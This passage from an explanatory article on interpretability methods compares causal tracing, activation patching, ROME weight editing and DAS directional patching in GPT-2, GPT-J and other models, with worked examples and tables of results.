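Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so a model with backups would perform better. But Chinchilla shows the same behaviour, and its developers trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

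They measured how whole layers affect the final logits, not whether models also repair a feature partway through a text, such as the sentiment at a comma. The example with heads A and B is therefore possible, but nobody has measured it. If models do make such repairs, removing the sentiment direction in a single layer would understate the direction's importance. Tigges and colleagues' ablations would avoid this problem because they remove the direction in every layer.

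### Noise or a different subject?

Self-repair complicates methods that remove part of the model's computation. Causal tracing has a different weakness: its results depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with swapping in a similar name. They built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL.

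With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as in the original traces, but this peak was no longer prominent when the names were swapped instead. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

The two corruptions remove different information, which may partly explain the different answers. Noise can hide that the subject is a European landmark, while swapping in the Colosseum hides only what distinguishes the two buildings. An MLP layer that adds "European landmark" would then matter in the noise experiment but not in the swap experiment.

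Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence comes from running GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". In normal runs, the heads that copy the answer put an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary". When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the pattern stayed the same except that the two names swapped places. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

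The researchers then restored the heads that steer the copying heads away from "John". This recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently disturbed more than the information they wanted to remove.

They do not call the noise results illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, GPT-J even showed a sharper peak with swaps than with noise. They recommend swapping names and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

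The choice of words to corrupt also affects which heads a technique finds. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three main heads that copy the name. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique, because it changed the names those heads copy.

### Probabilities, logits and groups of layers

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, whereas most circuit studies use the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda compared the two metrics by restoring MLP outputs at every token of the subject's name. The table gives the total effect at the last token of the name divided by the total effect at the middle tokens.

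| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject position matters far more than the middle of the name when judged by probability. The two are much closer in importance when judged by logit difference, and with noise the middle of the name matters more.

The softmax function can produce such a gap. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −6 to −3 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2% to 4.7%. Raising it by another 3, to zero, raises the probability to 50%. Measuring effects by probability therefore gives a lot of weight to activations that bring the right answer close to being the more likely one, and almost none to activations that raise the logit difference by the same amount from a much lower starting point.

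This weakens the evidence from causal tracing that the last subject position is special, but the attention knockouts still support that view. In those experiments, GPT-2 XL usually kept its prediction when the end of the prompt could attend to no part of the name except the last subject position.

Measuring probability can also hide components that lower the right answer's score. In GPT-2 small, swapping the names left the right name with a probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. The researchers found both heads known to lower the right name's score when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

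The results also depend on how many layers researchers restore together. Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time because restoring single layers had little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several layers together with the sum of their separate effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original study, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Either the layers compute something together, or restoring them all stops corrupted information from entering partway through. In both cases, it would be a mistake to attribute the group's effect to the layer in the centre.

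### Early or middle MLP layers?

The early and middle layers can both matter. Removing an early layer also removes input that later layers need, so Geva and colleagues' method credits early layers with work that middle layers complete.

Two quite different methods support the broader claim that MLP layers add information about the subject at the end of its name. The evidence for a special store of facts around layers 15 to 17 is weak, because the peak there depends on using noise and on restoring several layers together.

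### Attention heads or MLP layers as extractors?

The MLP layers at the last position of Pythia-2.8b contribute heavily to the output when measured by direct attribution. But they would seldom produce an extraction event, because they raise the scores of many plausible answers at once.

The late MLP layers in Chinchilla lower the top answer's logit. A study that counts only the cases where a layer ranks the answer first would not measure this effect. The studies therefore disagree about extraction partly because they count different things.

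Different measures can't explain the difference between GPT-2 XL and the multilingual models, because Fierro and colleagues used the same measure as Geva and colleagues. Either the models divide the work between attention and MLP layers differently, or vocabulary projection works less well on the attention outputs of XGLM and EuroLLM. Researchers could test these explanations by swapping the attention and MLP outputs separately at the layers where the answer appears. If attention supplies the answer and the MLP layer only translates it, swapping the attention output should be enough to change the fact the model outputs.

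### Editing a fact in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, and the edits worked. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether this success confirmed that the tracing had found where the model stores facts.

They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring the MLP outputs of five layers at a time. They then used Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, to replace each fact with a false one. In separate trials they edited one of nine layers between 1 and 28. Their main measure of success was the gain in the false answer's probability p as a share of the largest possible gain:

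rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before the edit) / (1 − p before the edit)

Edits at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, scored 99% on average, and edits at every other layer except the last averaged above 96%. Yet tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was near zero.

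The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in the scores each factor could explain.

| Used to predict the score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The contrast may be weaker than it looks from these figures. Nearly all edits to layers other than the last succeeded, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for the tracing effect to explain.

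But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and in these tests scores varied more within a layer. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing. Even then, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

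Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows which vectors carry a fact during a run, whereas an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do.

ROME could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing an MLP layer that never stored "Paris". The layer multiplies its neurons' activations x by an output matrix W. ROME changes the matrix to W + abᵀ, which adds the vector (b · x) a to the layer's output, whatever W contains. If b matches the activations for "Eiffel Tower" and later layers turn a into "Rome", the model will place the tower in Rome.

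A successful edit shows that later layers respond to new information from the edited layer, but not where the old information came from.

### Patching along a dormant pathway

The same problem can arise without changing any weights. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

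Their simplest example is a network with three hidden values, h₁, h₂ and h₃. For an input x, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network therefore returns its input, which reaches the output only through h₃. The table shows the result of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
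| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5 without changing h₃, because its direction combines h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ in h₁, but h₁ can't affect the output. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is always zero in ordinary runs. Patching along both at once uses the difference in h₁ to change h₂. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant.

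MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the layer's output.

The researchers looked for an example in the task with Mary and John. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names to avoid, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to find the answer. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these groups, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. The researchers used DAS to fit one direction to the activations inside this MLP and another to the residual stream after layer 8. In the table, a fall of 100% means that the average logit difference drops to zero.

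| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, only the part that the main copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

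Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence anything by itself. They could also find such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They conclude that patching the MLP direction creates a pathway instead of revealing an existing one.

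The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the copying heads' attention is most sensitive to, which the researchers had computed without DAS.

They found the first pattern again in factual recall. For a pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, they fitted a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model place one landmark in the other's city. The patches often succeeded, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole layer. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits also closely resembled interventions along a single direction in the MLP activations, and these interventions also failed without their disconnected part. This could explain Hase and colleagues' result, because such directions should exist in many MLP layers whether or not those layers store the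 fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they accept that such directions exist but regard their existence as a fact about how networks represent information. They see no reason to expect a genuine representation to avoid the disconnected dimensions.

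They mainly argue that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the small network, h₃ is plainly the value that matters, but the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Directional patching normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. Working through the patch therefore shows that rescaling reduces the problem, contrary to a footnote in the reply, which says it makes the problem worse. But the test still can't distinguish directions in the small network, because the dormant direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 once its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled.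 The small network has only one output, so the connected parts of all directions differ only in length. GPT-2's MLP layers have 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there, but the small network can't show how reliably it does so.

Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, and they would treat that as finding nothing. They point out that a percentage change in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of an answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves even though the prediction hardly changes.

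The average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A 46.7% fall in that difference makes the right name only about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large shift for one component, since three components with the same effect would together reverse the prediction.

The objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only make the model give the other fact's answer, which wouldn't show how it recalls facts in general. The result still supports their warning that a successful patch is weak evidence. Overfitting can't explain the result for Mary and John, because they tested that direction on new names and sentence templates.

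In practice, the two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, intervening on the direction DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of predictions, while intervening on the one it found in the MLP flipped about 4%. Neither side would use the MLP direction as evidence that this layer tracks which name to avoid.

### What this means for the sentiment direction

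Tigges and colleagues fitted their DAS directions in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. All information at a position passes through this stream, so earlier components can't bypass the patch there, and every part of the stream is connected to at least one later component. The main objection to the MLP direction therefore doesn't apply, but DAS can still exaggerate an effect in the residual stream.

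Suppose favourable and hostile texts differ by Δ = (2, 0), and a later head reads the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). Patching along a direction d changes what the head reads by

(Δ · d)(d · r)

The first factor is how much the texts differ along d, and the second is how well d matches the direction the head reads. The mean difference gives d = (1, 0). DAS would look for the d that makes the product of the two factors largest, which lies halfway between Δ and r, at about (0.89, 0.45).

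| Patch | Change in what the head reads |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| DAS | 1.79 × 0.89 = 1.6 |
| Whole vector | 1.2 |

The two directions have a cosine of 0.89, close to the 0.87 between DAS and the mean difference in GPT-2 small. Yet the DAS direction has an effect one third larger than the other direction, and larger than swapping the whole vector. The extra effect comes from changing the second entry, where the texts don't differ. This is a mild version of the dormant pathway. It may also be why the DAS direction for Mary and John lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while the whole residual stream vector lowered it by only 123.6%.

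Directions that look alike can thus have different effects without either result being wrong. For sentiment, the contrast is harder to interpret because the published similarities come from the first layer of five models, while the patching results come from the best layer of a sixth, Pythia-1.4b. The directions in that layer may be less alike.

The share of flipped verdicts also exaggerates the gap between DAS and the mean difference. On the Treebank, DAS changed the logit difference 1.7 times as much but flipped about three times as many verdicts. A verdict flips only when the change reaches 50%, and the average change with DAS was just below that.

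The simpler methods choose a direction without using the model's predictions, so they can't search for a dormant pathway. Patching along the mean difference, one of these methods, flipped far more verdicts than patching along random directions. The claim that later layers use a sentiment direction therefore doesn't depend on DAS. The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the extra effect measured with DAS may come from changes that ordinary reviews don't produce.

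In Pythia-1.4b, swapping the whole vector on the same Treebank pairs would show whether the DAS swap has a larger effect than the full difference between the texts. Researchers could also split the model's DAS direction into the part along the mean difference and the part at right angles to it. If the second part adds much of the effect even though favourable and hostile reviews hardly differ along it, DAS has exaggerated the result.

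### Several methods on one model

In studies from 2025 and 2026, different methods gave different answers even on the same model, so differences between models can't be the only cause. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that how closely the results of noising and denoising matched depended on the prompts. In Qwen models, early attention seemed to matter little in one test and a great deal in another. In Gemma, "Texas" could be read much earlier with the J-lens than with vocabulary projection.

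Combining methods helps most when their errors differ. Two ablations can both miss a component because the same backup compensates for it, but direct attribution can still detect that component's contribution. The table lists what each method changes and its most likely error.

| Method | What it intervenes on | What it can show | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | Nothing | Which component wrote a value | Gives no credit to components that supplied the input |
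| Vocabulary projection | Nothing | Which words a vector favours | Misses information that later layers still have to convert |
| Ablation | A component's output or one direction | Whether the model depends on it | Understates components that others can replace |
| Attention knockout | Attention between two positions | Whether the model needs the direct route | Leaves indirect routes open |
| Causal tracing with noise | The subject's embeddings, then chosen activations | Which activations can restore the answer | Creates unusual states, and groups of layers can inflate the peak |
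| Patching between similar prompts | Chosen activations | Which activations carry the difference between the prompts | Misses what the prompts share |
| Path patching | What one component passes to another | Which component feeds which | Leaves open what the components compute |
| Patching along a DAS direction | The projection onto that direction | Whether later layers respond to the change | Can use a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs |
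| Editing weights | The weights of one or more layers | Whether a change there can alter the answer | Researchers mistake the edited layer for the place where the model stored the fact |
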